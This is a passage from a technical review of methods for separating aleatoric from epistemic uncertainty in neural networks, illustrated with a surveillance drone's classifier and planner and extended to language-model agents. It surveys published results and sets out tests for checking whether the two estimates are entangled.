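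Kirsch also hypothesizes that a single wide network behaves like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on digits, the networks did disagree less as they got wider, with little change in accuracy. Kirsch then searched one wide network for ten sub-networks that used different weights but still classified the training digits well. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. This is suggestive, but the search was designed to find variety and may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch says other explanations remain possible.

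Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, regard mutual information as a sound measure and instead attribute the problem to ensembles' poor approximation of the range of plausible models. They propose an extra training term, the conflictual loss, and report that it restores the expected behaviour without harming performance or calibration.

### Values that five models cannot produce

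Christensen and colleagues found that the entropy formula itself also contributes to the collapse, because some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values cannot occur with a finite number of models.

Take five models and two labels, and suppose the aleatoric part is exactly zero. Every model must then give a probability of 0 or 1, so their average can only be a multiple of 0.2, and the epistemic part can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. To reach a value in between, at least one model has to be unsure, which adds a fifth of its entropy to the aleatoric part. The entropy of one model is at most ln 2 when there are two labels, so all the impossible pairs have an aleatoric part of at most

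ln 2 / N = 0.693 / 5 = 0.139 nats

The restriction matters most when the displayed score is high. At 97%, the total uncertainty is 0.135 nats. In a five-model ensemble, the epistemic part is at most 0.050 nats, which happens when four models give 100% and the fifth gives 85%. The other 0.085 nats are aleatoric. An alarm set at 0.06 nats of epistemic uncertainty could therefore never go off for a score of 97% or more. Above a score of about 93%, the aleatoric part is always larger than the epistemic part in a five-model ensemble, though adding models loosens the restriction.

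| Number of models | ln 2 / N (nats) | Largest possible epistemic part at a score of 97% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.139 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.074 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.121 |

Christensen and colleagues proved where the boundary of the impossible region lies for two labels. For three or more labels, its location is a conjecture, which their simulations and trained networks support.

They also trained image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million parameters. Both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty shrank as the networks grew, and the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, and the boundary forces the epistemic part below the aleatoric part when confidence is high. The researchers present this as one of the causes of the collapse.

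Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share, partly because the formula tends to underestimate disagreement when there are few members. After a standard correction for this, the average epistemic estimate stayed mostly flat as the ensemble grew. A larger ensemble therefore gives a better estimate of how much such networks disagree, but it can't reveal an error that all its members share.

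Despite the collapse, these classifiers could still detect unfamiliar images. Christensen and colleagues kept three types of image out of training, and detection of those types improved with larger networks and with larger ensembles. A shrinking estimate can still be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, but it can also fall below a fixed alarm threshold. If the drone's engineers install a larger network and keep the old threshold, the operator may get fewer alarms even though the new network is better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

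### Treating a low reading as a lower bound

A display should treat the epistemic estimate as a lower bound. A high reading from a well-fitted model is evidence of ignorance, but a low reading means only that the chosen method found little disagreement, so the screen should never present it as "familiar object". The lower bound is a precaution, not a guarantee, because a badly fitted model can overestimate epistemic uncertainty, as the Laplace approximation did with 100 training points.

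An input's familiarity has to be measured separately. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position* (a different paper with the same short title), argue that any meaningful analysis must include uncertainty about the domain as a third source, alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) found that, on a simple two-dimensional problem, Bayesian neural networks and dropout did not give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, whereas Gaussian processes always did. But the Gaussian process in the table above captured only a fifth of the reference variance with 100 training points, so a method that responds to distance can still underestimate ignorance about ordinary inputs.

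Jiménez and colleagues make three recommendations for safety-critical use:

1. Assess the model's bias separately, using held-out data or the knowledge of experts in the field.
2. Treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be reduced.
3. Use several complementary methods, because they capture different components of uncertainty.

The drone's engineers can check the range estimates for bias by comparing them with surveyed distances, one vehicle type at a time. Random noise cancels over hundreds of images, so if the estimates for lorries are still 2 m too long on average, the networks share an error. Held-out images cannot reveal a mistake about a vehicle that appears in none of them, but an analyst who knows what drives in the area can help. The second method should be of a different kind, such as a distance detector, because another ensemble trained on the same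 images would probably share the first one's errors. If the detector flags the excavator and the ensemble shows no disagreement, the display should keep the alarm, because a low reading from one method does not justify dismissing a warning from the other.

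## Testing whether the two estimates measure different things

A test must check that each estimate rises with its own cause and stays level when only the other cause changes. Suppose the drone's software computes only total uncertainty and shows it twice, once as "ambiguous image" and once as "unknown vehicle". Blur raises the "ambiguous image" number and a new type of truck raises the "unknown vehicle" number, so the display passes if the test checks each number only against its own cause. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* to prove that such a test isn't enough.

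Estimates are entangled when they rise and fall together instead of tracking different causes. The drone's engineers can look for entanglement with five tests, listed roughly from least to most demanding.

### Correlate the two estimates

The engineers run the classifier on a few thousand held-out images of familiar vehicles and compute the rank correlation between the two estimates. They should expect a value well below 1. A value near 1 means both estimates put the images in almost the same order, so the second number gives the operator almost no new information.

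The usual reference point is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which reimplemented 19 methods and ran 18 of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The other method had memory and stability problems at that scale. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy formula applies to them. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

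Some of this correlation comes from the data. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so models also have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this effect alone would produce a correlation of at most 0.45, by comparing disagreement among human labellers with epistemic estimates from a different formula. This limit is rough because it relies on the models' own estimates, but it is still far below 0.78.

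They found a much lower correlation, 0.15, when they paired a plain classifier's score with a Mahalanobis distance detector. The detector also recognised artificially corrupted photographs better than any other method. However, it was the only method tuned on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, level two of five, and its advantage disappeared at level three. A low correlation proves little by itself, since random numbers would correlate even less with the classifier's score.

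de Jong and colleagues reject correlation as a measure of failure altogether. If the two true uncertainties go together in the data, accurate estimates must go together too. This is likely for the drone, because distant vehicles are blurrier and may also be rarer in the training images. The engineers can reduce the problem by computing the correlation separately for vehicles at similar distances. A high value is then a good reason for suspicion, but the verdict has to come from tests that change one cause at a time.

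### Add sensor noise to familiar vehicles

For this test, the engineers add noise in steps to held-out images of well-known vehicles. The aleatoric estimate should rise as detail disappears, while the epistemic estimate should stay nearly level because the vehicles are familiar. If the epistemic estimate also rises, the display may prompt the operator to consult an analyst when she needs a closer pass.

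Heavy noise or fog can confound this test because it may itself be unfamiliar to the model. If every training image came from a clear day, a foggy image is both ambiguous and unlike the training data, so both estimates should rise. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) describes this problem in software that outlines the hippocampus in brain scans. Poorer image quality raises aleatoric uncertainty, but it can also increase disagreement in an ensemble if it affects some members more than others.

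Researchers use the same manipulation for opposite purposes. Mucsányi and colleagues treated blurred and noisy photographs as unfamiliar inputs that the epistemic estimate should flag. Inoshita and Ueno (2026) did the same in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, a study of software that reads facial expressions. A rise in the epistemic estimate is therefore a success in both studies but would be a failure in a simple noise test on the drone.

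The engineers can avoid this problem by measuring how noisy the training images are and at first keeping the noise in the test images within that range. Both estimates may rise once the noise goes beyond it. To find out whether the epistemic rise was justified, the engineers can add equally noisy images to the training set and retrain. If the epistemic estimate falls back and the aleatoric one stays high, the noise had been unfamiliar. If the epistemic estimate stays high, it is probably responding to the ambiguity.

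de Jong and colleagues avoid the trap in another way, by leaving the images alone and randomly swapping the labels of a growing share of the training set, from none to all of it in steps of 10%. The labels become less predictable, so the aleatoric estimate should rise, but the images are no less familiar. On CIFAR-10, the entropy formula kept the epistemic estimate fairly level. Kendall and Gal's method for class labels, which predicts noise in the raw scores, raised both estimates. Swapped labels can't show how the classifier handles a noisy camera, so the drone project needs both versions of the test.

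The entropy formula can also produce a false pass. With two labels, the total can't exceed 0.693 nats, so once noise raises the aleatoric part to 0.65, the epistemic part can be at most 0.043, even if the true epistemic uncertainty is high. The engineers should judge the test at moderate noise, before the scores approach fifty-fifty.

### Withhold a whole vehicle type

The engineers next remove every image of one vehicle type from the training set, retrain, and compare both uncertainty estimates for that type with those for familiar vehicles seen at similar distances and in similar weather. Each estimate's score is its AUROC, the share of unfamiliar-familiar pairs in which the unfamiliar vehicle gets the higher reading. The test passes if the epistemic estimate scores well above 50% and higher than the aleatoric estimate. The engineers should repeat the test for several vehicle types, since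 detection in the radar ship tests depended heavily on which type was missing.

Image classifiers often fail this test. In their work on the entropy formula, Christensen and colleagues withheld three types of image, and the aleatoric estimate often detected those types better than the epistemic estimate did.

The same researchers turned this kind of comparison into a score. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, divide the performance of the estimate that theory recommends for a task by the performance of the other estimate. If the ratio is R, the score is

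Δ = (arctan R − π/4) / (π/4)

The score, Δ, is zero when both estimates do equally well. If the epistemic estimate detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.80 and the aleatoric estimate does so with an AUROC of 0.60, Δ is 0.18. Swapping the two results gives −0.18. The researchers warn that the formula, the network or the task can also affect the score, so it is better for comparing methods than for judging one alone.

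They trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods to outline lung nodules, throat tumours and parts of the eye. The unfamiliar images were artificially degraded scans and, for the eye, photographs from two other makes of camera. In most cases, the estimate that theory recommends did better. Ensembles detected unfamiliar images best and had the most favourable scores. For the other epistemic methods, detection still varied with the choice of aleatoric method, which shouldn't happen if the two estimates are separate.

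In every combination with a real epistemic component, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one. The researchers multiplied the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding the two, but this did not help, and the total remained close to the aleatoric estimate.

The aleatoric estimate may be meaningless for the withheld vehicle type. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) fitted networks to a wavy curve whose noise grew steadily with the input, training on inputs from 0 to 10 and testing up to 15. Beyond 10, the ensemble's noise estimate stayed flat although the true noise kept growing. The engineers therefore shouldn't require a particular aleatoric reading for the withheld type.

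### Shrink the training set

De Jong and colleagues retrain the classifier on 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the training images, keeping the mix of types and the test images the same. The epistemic estimate should rise as the training set shrinks, while the aleatoric estimate should stay level because the test images are no more ambiguous than before. If the aleatoric estimate changes, it includes some epistemic uncertainty as well as noise in the image.

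The smaller sets need proportionally more passes through the data, or the test can't separate the effect of too few images from the effect of too little training. With these extra passes, the aleatoric estimates in their main experiments usually rose as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had mostly found that they fell. The training schedule may explain the difference, since extra passes over a few images can make a network overconfident. Both results fail the test because the estimates change with the size of the training set.

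The clearest result comes from an ensemble that de Jong and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet. They varied the size of the training set in one experiment and the share of swapped labels in another, then correlated each estimate with the resulting loss of accuracy.

| Estimate | Cause changed | Ideal correlation | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Swapped labels | 1 | 0.001 |
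| Epistemic | Training set size | 1 | 0.026 |
| Aleatoric | Training set size | 0 | 0.947 |
| Epistemic | Swapped labels | 0 | 0.015 |

The epistemic estimate passed both of its tests, but the aleatoric estimate responded almost as strongly to missing training data as to noise. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, which is the average of the four distances, is 0.248. Nearly all of it comes from the third row, so the drone's engineers should record all four distances instead of the average.

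Starting from a pretrained network can make the separation worse. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimates were very small, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the cause it should have ignored. A project with few military images will probably start from a pretrained network too. Inoshita and Ueno also started from pretrained networks, using five of them, and their epistemic estimates rose with image corruption when they retrained the whole network but not when they kept most of it fixed. It is unclear why their result was better than the CIFAR-10 result.

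### Compare each estimate with an outside signal

The last test compares the estimates with information from outside the classifier. To measure ambiguity, the engineers have several analysts label the same images independently and record how much the analysts disagree. To test for ignorance, they use images with a known shift, such as footage from a new camera or season. The aleatoric estimate should follow the analysts' disagreement more closely than the epistemic one does, and the epistemic estimate should be better at separating shifted images from ordinary ones. If one estimate does better in both comparisons, or if the two perform almost equally, the engineers have no good basis for displaying two separate explanations.

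In the ImageNet benchmark, almost every method had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with disagreement among human labellers. The distance detector's correlation was about zero, which is appropriate for an estimate of ignorance.

Inoshita and Ueno did better on faces. Each picture came with ten people's votes on the expression, but the networks trained only on the winning label, so the spread of votes remained a fairly independent check. The aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.657 with disagreement among the voters, and the epistemic estimate at 0.586. The difference is statistically clear but small, so the epistemic estimate also carries a lot of information about ambiguity. On corrupted pictures at the highest severity, the epistemic estimate's average AUROC was 0.699, so it ranked about three in ten pairs wrongly. Both estimates rose under corruption.

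Even this partial separation was useful. Inoshita and Ueno wrote a rule that rejects a picture if the epistemic estimate is high, reports it as ambiguous if only the aleatoric estimate is high, and accepts it otherwise. When compared with a rule based on one number that rejected unfamiliar pictures at the same rate, it kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous but familiar faces. Another network, trained on the full spread of votes, predicted disagreement slightly better, at 0.671, but could not distinguish an ambiguous face from an unfamiliar one.

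Mukherjee and colleagues report a more complete success with their text classifier. Its two estimates can still rise on the same inputs, because the parameters behind them work from the same internal representation of the text. The researchers therefore go too far when they argue that the estimates cannot collapse into one score because they come from different parameters. They also trained the output that gives the aleatoric estimate on annotators' disagreement, the same kind of signal they later used to test it, which makes the test easier to pass than it was for the faces.

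The results also varied by dataset. With one of the base models, the aleatoric estimate's correlation with annotators' disagreement was 0.742 for restaurant reviews, 0.412 for toxic posts and 0.183 for emotions. The epistemic estimate's correlation with errors was at most 0.251 on those three datasets. Errors are an imperfect check on the epistemic estimate, because they come from ambiguous texts as well as from the model's lack of knowledge.

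Analysts' disagreement has a similar weakness. If a vehicle is new to some of the analysts, they may disagree about even a sharp image. The engineers should therefore use vehicles that all the analysts know. They should also show the analysts only the image the classifier received, without maps or other intelligence.

### Why published results differ

Simulated data can make separation look easier than it is. ValUES, a 2024 framework by Kahl and colleagues for testing uncertainty in image segmentation, found that methods which separated the two kinds of uncertainty well in simulated data did not consistently do so in real images. Some epistemic estimates also picked up disagreement among annotators, according to the summary by Christensen and colleagues. The segmentation study notes that ValUES simulated ambiguity in street scenes by flipping labels at random, a pattern that a hand-written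 rule could reproduce exactly. No such rule is available for real ambiguity, which depends on haze, angle and distance.

Simulated data are still useful for finding mistakes in the software. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic datasets with known label probabilities, so engineers can compare both estimates with the true values. A method that fails on these datasets is unlikely to work on the drone, but even a method that passes needs to be tested on real footage.

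Researchers also reach different conclusions because they choose different tests. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares 14 methods on image collections with repeated human labels. It measures how well each epistemic estimate identifies regret, the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Under the same setup, the methods ranked differently at identifying regret than at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and an estimate that did well on one test could do poorly on another.

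The results also depend on the network and the formula. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baur, Samek and Ma (2025) tested 13 methods on two kinds of network and reported strengths and limitations specific to the method and the type of network. Results for Flipout, a method that treats a network's parameters as random, differed widely between studies. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori found that it gave zero epistemic uncertainty even for unfamiliar inputs. In later experiments by de Jong and colleagues, Flipout had the lowest average disentanglement error of the four methods when they used the entropy formula.

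De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain some of the differences in the ImageNet benchmark, which used pretrained networks. It can't explain all of them, because they report that the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks were not pretrained, yet those networks' two estimates correlated even more strongly. Results on small images also don't reliably predict results on larger ones. For nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks, the rankings of the methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet correlated at 0.5 or less. The drone's engineers can use the literature to decide which methods to try, but only tests on their own network and footage can show whether the two estimates are separate.

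### A pass-or-fail sheet for the drone

The engineers should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, and repeat each retraining test from several random starts. The sheet below is for the five-model ensemble. The pass marks are illustrative and all the results are invented. On ordinary images of familiar vehicles, the aleatoric estimate averages 0.20 nats and the epistemic estimate 0.03 nats.

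| Test | Pass mark | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation at similar distances | Below 0.5 | 0.62 | Suspicious |
| Noise within the training range | Aleatoric up by half, epistemic up by less than 0.01 | Aleatoric 0.41, epistemic 0.03 | Pass |
| Noise beyond the training range | Any epistemic rise mostly disappears after retraining with such noise | Epistemic 0.09, then 0.04 after retraining | Pass |
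| Withheld rocket launcher | Epistemic AUROC at least 75% and above aleatoric | Epistemic 81%, aleatoric 66% | Pass |
| Withheld excavator | Same | Epistemic 38%, aleatoric 44% | Fail |
| Training set cut to 10% | Epistemic at least doubles, aleatoric changes by less than 10% | Epistemic 0.08, aleatoric 0.29 | Epistemic passes, aleatoric fails |
| Analysts' disagreement | Aleatoric correlation at least 0.5 and 0.1 above epistemic | Aleatoric 0.58, epistemic 0.41 | Pass |
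| Footage from a new camera | Epistemic AUROC at least 70% and above aleatoric | Epistemic 72%, aleatoric 61% | Pass |

The correlation between the two estimates is 0.62, which is higher than the engineers hoped. But some vehicles may be both hard to see and rare in training, so the estimates could be correlated even if they measure different things. Because the correlation doesn't settle the question, the engineers continue testing.

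When the noise was within the training range, the aleatoric estimate doubled and the epistemic estimate did not change. For ordinary haze, the display can reasonably attribute the uncertainty to the image.

The epistemic estimate tripled when image noise exceeded the training range. After the engineers retrained with equally noisy images, it fell almost to its normal level, so most of the rise came from unfamiliar conditions. Without the retraining, the rise would have looked like entanglement between the two estimates.

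The epistemic estimate was higher for the withheld rocket launcher than for a familiar vehicle in 81% of pairs, so the ensemble can detect at least some new types.

The AUROC for the withheld excavator is 38%, which is worse than chance. The models agree about excavators more than they do about most familiar vehicles, so lowering the alarm threshold would mainly produce false alarms. Averaging this result with the launcher's would give about 60% and hide the failure.

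Training on a smaller set raised the epistemic estimate, as it should, but it also raised the aleatoric estimate by 45% on the same images. For a vehicle type with few training examples, the display may therefore attribute uncertainty to the camera and recommend another pass when the operator needs an analyst.

Judging by the analysts' disagreement, the aleatoric estimate is clearly the better guide to what people find ambiguous. The epistemic estimate's correlation of 0.41 with that disagreement shows some overlap, as there was with the faces.

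In the new-camera test, the epistemic estimate passes by only two percentage points. With a few hundred images, that margin could be due to chance, so the engineers should collect more footage before relying on it.

With these results, the engineers could use a high epistemic reading as a reason to call an analyst. A low reading would not rule out a new vehicle type, and they could not trust the "ambiguous image" explanation for rarely seen types. If they add a distance detector to catch the excavator, they have to test it with the same sheet, including at noise levels they did not use to tune it.

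## Agents that plan and agents built on language models

A drone that plans its own flights can also show its operator the chance that a plan will succeed. It estimates this with a world model, a program that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the drone's action. The drone simulates the flight many times, with different random gusts each time, and counts the successes. Engineers can train several world models on the same flight records and average their results, as they do with an ensemble of classifiers.

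Suppose the operator wants a photograph of a bridge, and the screen offers two plans, each with a "70% chance of success". Plan A crosses an exposed ridge, where gusts sometimes force the drone back, and every world model gives it 0.70. Plan B follows a valley where the drone has rarely flown. Half of the models give it 0.95 and half give it 0.45. The variance formula for class probabilities also works here:

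| Plan | Models' chance of success | Displayed | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ridge | 0.70 from all | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B, valley | 0.95 from half, 0.45 from half | 70% | 0.21 | 0.1475 | 0.0625 |

As with detections A and B, the same displayed chance always means the same total, so only the split can tell the plans apart.

The split matters if the operator can find out more before she chooses. If a scout flight into the valley showed which half of the models is right, she would choose plan B when its chance of success is 95% and plan A otherwise, raising her overall chance of success from 70% to (95% + 70%) / 2 = 82.5%. A scout flight over the ridge would not help her choose between the models, because they already agree about the ridge.

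It also matters if she repeats the plan. Over ten flights, the chance of fewer than five successes is about 5% for plan A and 25% for plan B, because whatever is true of the valley affects all ten flights.

Engineers need to run enough simulations of each model to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty reliably. With only ten simulated flights per model, chance alone would make the models' results for plan A differ, with a variance of 0.21 / 10 = 0.021, a third of plan B's real epistemic variance. With 1,000 flights per model, the variance due to chance falls to about 0.0002.

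### Giving each kind of risk its own weight

A planner can use the split itself, before any person sees it. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Draw one set of world-model parameters from the range that fits the data.
2. Simulate the plan many times with those parameters, using new random noise each time.
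3. Repeat both steps with other sets of parameters.
4. At each moment of the plan, compute the variance of the average cost between parameter sets (epistemic) and the average variance within each set (aleatoric).

The planner then looks for the behaviour that minimises

expected cost + the sum over all moments of √(β² × epistemic variance + γ² × aleatoric variance)

The designer chooses β and γ. If failure costs 1 and success costs 0, the two plans have these scores, where lower is better:

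| β (epistemic) | γ (aleatoric) | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Neither |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.68 | B |

An ordinary risk penalty, which sets β equal to γ, can't separate the plans however large it is.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the method in two simulators. In both, the world model learned from records of an existing controller that rarely varied its behaviour, so many situations were missing from the data. In a simulator with properties of real industrial systems, ignoring risk produced behaviour with a low cost in the world model but a high cost in the simulator. Penalising only epistemic risk gave the best compromise between cost and prediction error, and adding a penalty for aleatoric risk made the results worse. In a wind turbine simulator, the best compromises came from a heavy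 aleatoric penalty (γ = 7.5), which the researchers attribute to the strong effect of turbulence on cost. No single pair of weights suits every agent, so the drone's designer would have to tune them in a simulator of the drone.

Depeweg and colleagues also used epistemic uncertainty to choose which data to collect next. In one simulated task, it was highest in a region where the system was hard to predict, whereas a distance detector would have flagged the region with the least data. In two of three tasks, models trained on data chosen by epistemic uncertainty fitted new data better than models trained on data chosen by total uncertainty. In the third, they did about equally well.

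The method assumes that the real system resembles one of the sampled world models. If every flight record comes from calm weather, all the models may give plan B 0.95, which would make the epistemic penalty zero. This is the same problem as in the excavator example.

### Separate reasons for doubt about a mission

Even a correct split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty leaves out some reasons a plan might fail. The planner may have run out of time before it found a good route, or its goal may differ from what the operator wants. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2024) describes a framework called factorized machine self-confidence, in which an agent assesses five aspects of its own competence. The questions and readings below are invented examples of how the five might apply to plan B.

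| Factor | Question about the mission | Reading for plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How likely is an acceptable result? | Moderate |
| Model quality | Does the world model describe this valley well? | Low |
| Solver quality | Did the planner's shortcuts spoil the plan? | High confidence |
| Alignment quality | Does the planner's goal match the operator's? | High confidence |
| Past experience | How did similar missions go? | Low, with only two flights |

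Plan A would have the same outcome assessment as the other plan but a better model quality rating, so the operator could see why the two 70% figures don't mean the same thing.

Solver quality is hard to classify as either aleatoric or epistemic in the usual sense. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) explains that realistic planning problems are almost always too large to solve exactly, so planners rely on approximations that may not suit the task. If the solver limits the plan's quality, more computing time might help, but another observation or more training data will not.

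This framework computes confidence values from statistics that the planning algorithm produces while it works, whereas an earlier approach relied on experts to set them in advance for every scenario. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) lets each factor have its own scale, as long as it is clear which end means complete confidence. That makes the factors easier to compute, but the operator can't assume that 0.6 on one scale is worse than 0.8 on another. The 2018 version also allows an overall score. If a display showed only this score, the operator would again be unable to tell a poor model from a poor solver, since either could lower it by the same amount.

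### Why a language model's answers vary

Some agents use a language model to turn a person's words into actions or answers. Such a model has no fixed list of labels, so engineers often estimate its uncertainty by asking it the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning, and computing the entropy across the groups, which is called semantic entropy. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" go in the same group.

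Suppose the operator asks how long the drone can stay over the bridge. Half of the model's sampled answers are 20 minutes and half are 35, so the semantic entropy is 0.693 nats. If the answers differ because there are two bridges at different distances, the agent should ask which one she means. If there is only one bridge and the model doesn't know the battery's capacity, the agent should look it up.

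Training several large language models to see whether they disagree is usually too expensive, and many developers have no access to the parameters. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, therefore vary the question and keep the model fixed:

1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, such as one for each bridge.
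2. The answering model responds to each version several times.
3. The entropy of all the answers together is the total uncertainty.
4. The average entropy within each version is the epistemic estimate, and the remainder, which measures disagreement across versions, is the aleatoric estimate.

| Cause | Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Aleatoric (across) | Epistemic (within) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
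| Two bridges | Always 20 | Always 35 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unknown battery | Half 20, half 35 | Half 20, half 35 | 0 | 0.693 |

The arithmetic is the same as for an ensemble, but the epistemic and aleatoric labels are swapped, because one model answers every version and disagreement across versions comes from the wording. Hou and colleagues add that the uncertainty within versions measures missing knowledge only if unclear wording is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they concentrate on the disagreement across versions.

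They tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators had marked the ambiguous questions. The aleatoric estimate ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy, 55.0% for asking the model how ambiguous the question was, and 53.6% for the aleatoric part of an ensemble's uncertainty. The ensemble's five members were the same model prompted with different worked examples, which is a weak substitute for training the members separately.

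The score rose to 89.8% when the researchers used the collection's own clarifications instead of generated ones. On a second set, whose ambiguities were deliberately obvious, the score was 81.3% with generated clarifications and 96.7% with the set's own. The method's main weakness is therefore that a model may not generate the other meaning. A model that has no information about the second bridge, for example, will not write the clarification that reveals the ambiguity.

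*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* objects to the labels, because Hou and colleagues call the uncertainty aleatoric and then suggest reducing it by asking the user. The paper counts uncertainty as epistemic if some available experiment, such as a clarifying question, can reduce it. This definition is more consistent and doesn't change the calculation. It also lets the agent choose the question that should remove the most entropy. In the example, "Which bridge?" would remove all 0.693 nats, while "Which camera?" would remove none.

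### Questions with several right answers

Clarification cannot help when a clear question has several correct answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare two medical questions. Asking which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks has one correct answer, insulin, but asking which medication to take for type 2 has several reasonable answers. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution of answers, and epistemic uncertainty as how far the model's distribution is from the true one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

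If there is only one right answer, the epistemic part is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees epistemic uncertainty. For example, with two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 80%, so the epistemic part is at least about 0.22 nats. Low entropy doesn't rule out epistemic uncertainty, because the model can be confident and wrong, but this is rare for a model that is accurate on average.

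The guarantee does not hold when a question has several right answers. One test question asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, and the estimated true distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that matches this distribution exactly has an entropy of 0.63 nats and no epistemic uncertainty, while one that answers Elsa 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.06 but an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89. Ranking the two models by semantic entropy therefore puts them in the wrong order. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can avoid this problem, because the same probabilities may be exactly right for one true distribution and far off for another.

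Ensembles have the same problem. If half the members always answer Elsa and half always answer Anna, their mutual information is as high as it can be for two answers. But if the truth is fifty-fifty, their average is exactly right.

Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA by counting how often each answer appeared with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. They used a language model to check that the passages stated the fact. They tested six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The scores below measure how well each estimate ranked questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers all six models.

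| Estimate | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Entropy weighted by relevance (SAR) | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Resistance to misleading context | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of internal activity | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

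Tomov and colleagues call this performance near-random, which is accurate for the ensembles on MAQA, but a score of 0.67 is still somewhat informative. No method is close to reliable as a warning on either collection.

The definition of truth is easier to dispute than the scores, because how often Wikipedia mentions an answer may not be how often a model should give it. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. Also, a model that always answers Elsa is never wrong, so its "ignorance" matters only if the user needs the full range of answers, as a doctor choosing between drugs might.

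The finding still applies to a planning agent. If four routes to the bridge are equally good and the agent proposes a different one each time, semantic entropy is high even though the agent may have all the information it needs. Engineers can reduce this problem by grouping the routes by outcome, such as whether the drone arrives with enough fuel. Tomov and colleagues go further and recommend training models to represent their own uncertainty instead of trying to extract it afterwards.

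*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are correct, so they miss errors that the model repeats every time. The five models that wrongly agreed on the excavator made this kind of error.

### Agents that ask, search and act

An agent can change its uncertainty during a task by asking a question, searching a database or using a sensor. In a 2025 position paper, Kirchhof and colleagues argue that interactive language-model agents need categories other than aleatoric and epistemic. The argument is strongest where the agent can choose among several remedies, because two labels aren't enough to distinguish them. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* separates uncertainty about what the user intends from uncertainty caused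 by the template that presents the request to the model. Engineers can measure the first by varying the clarification and the second by varying the template, in each case holding everything else fixed.

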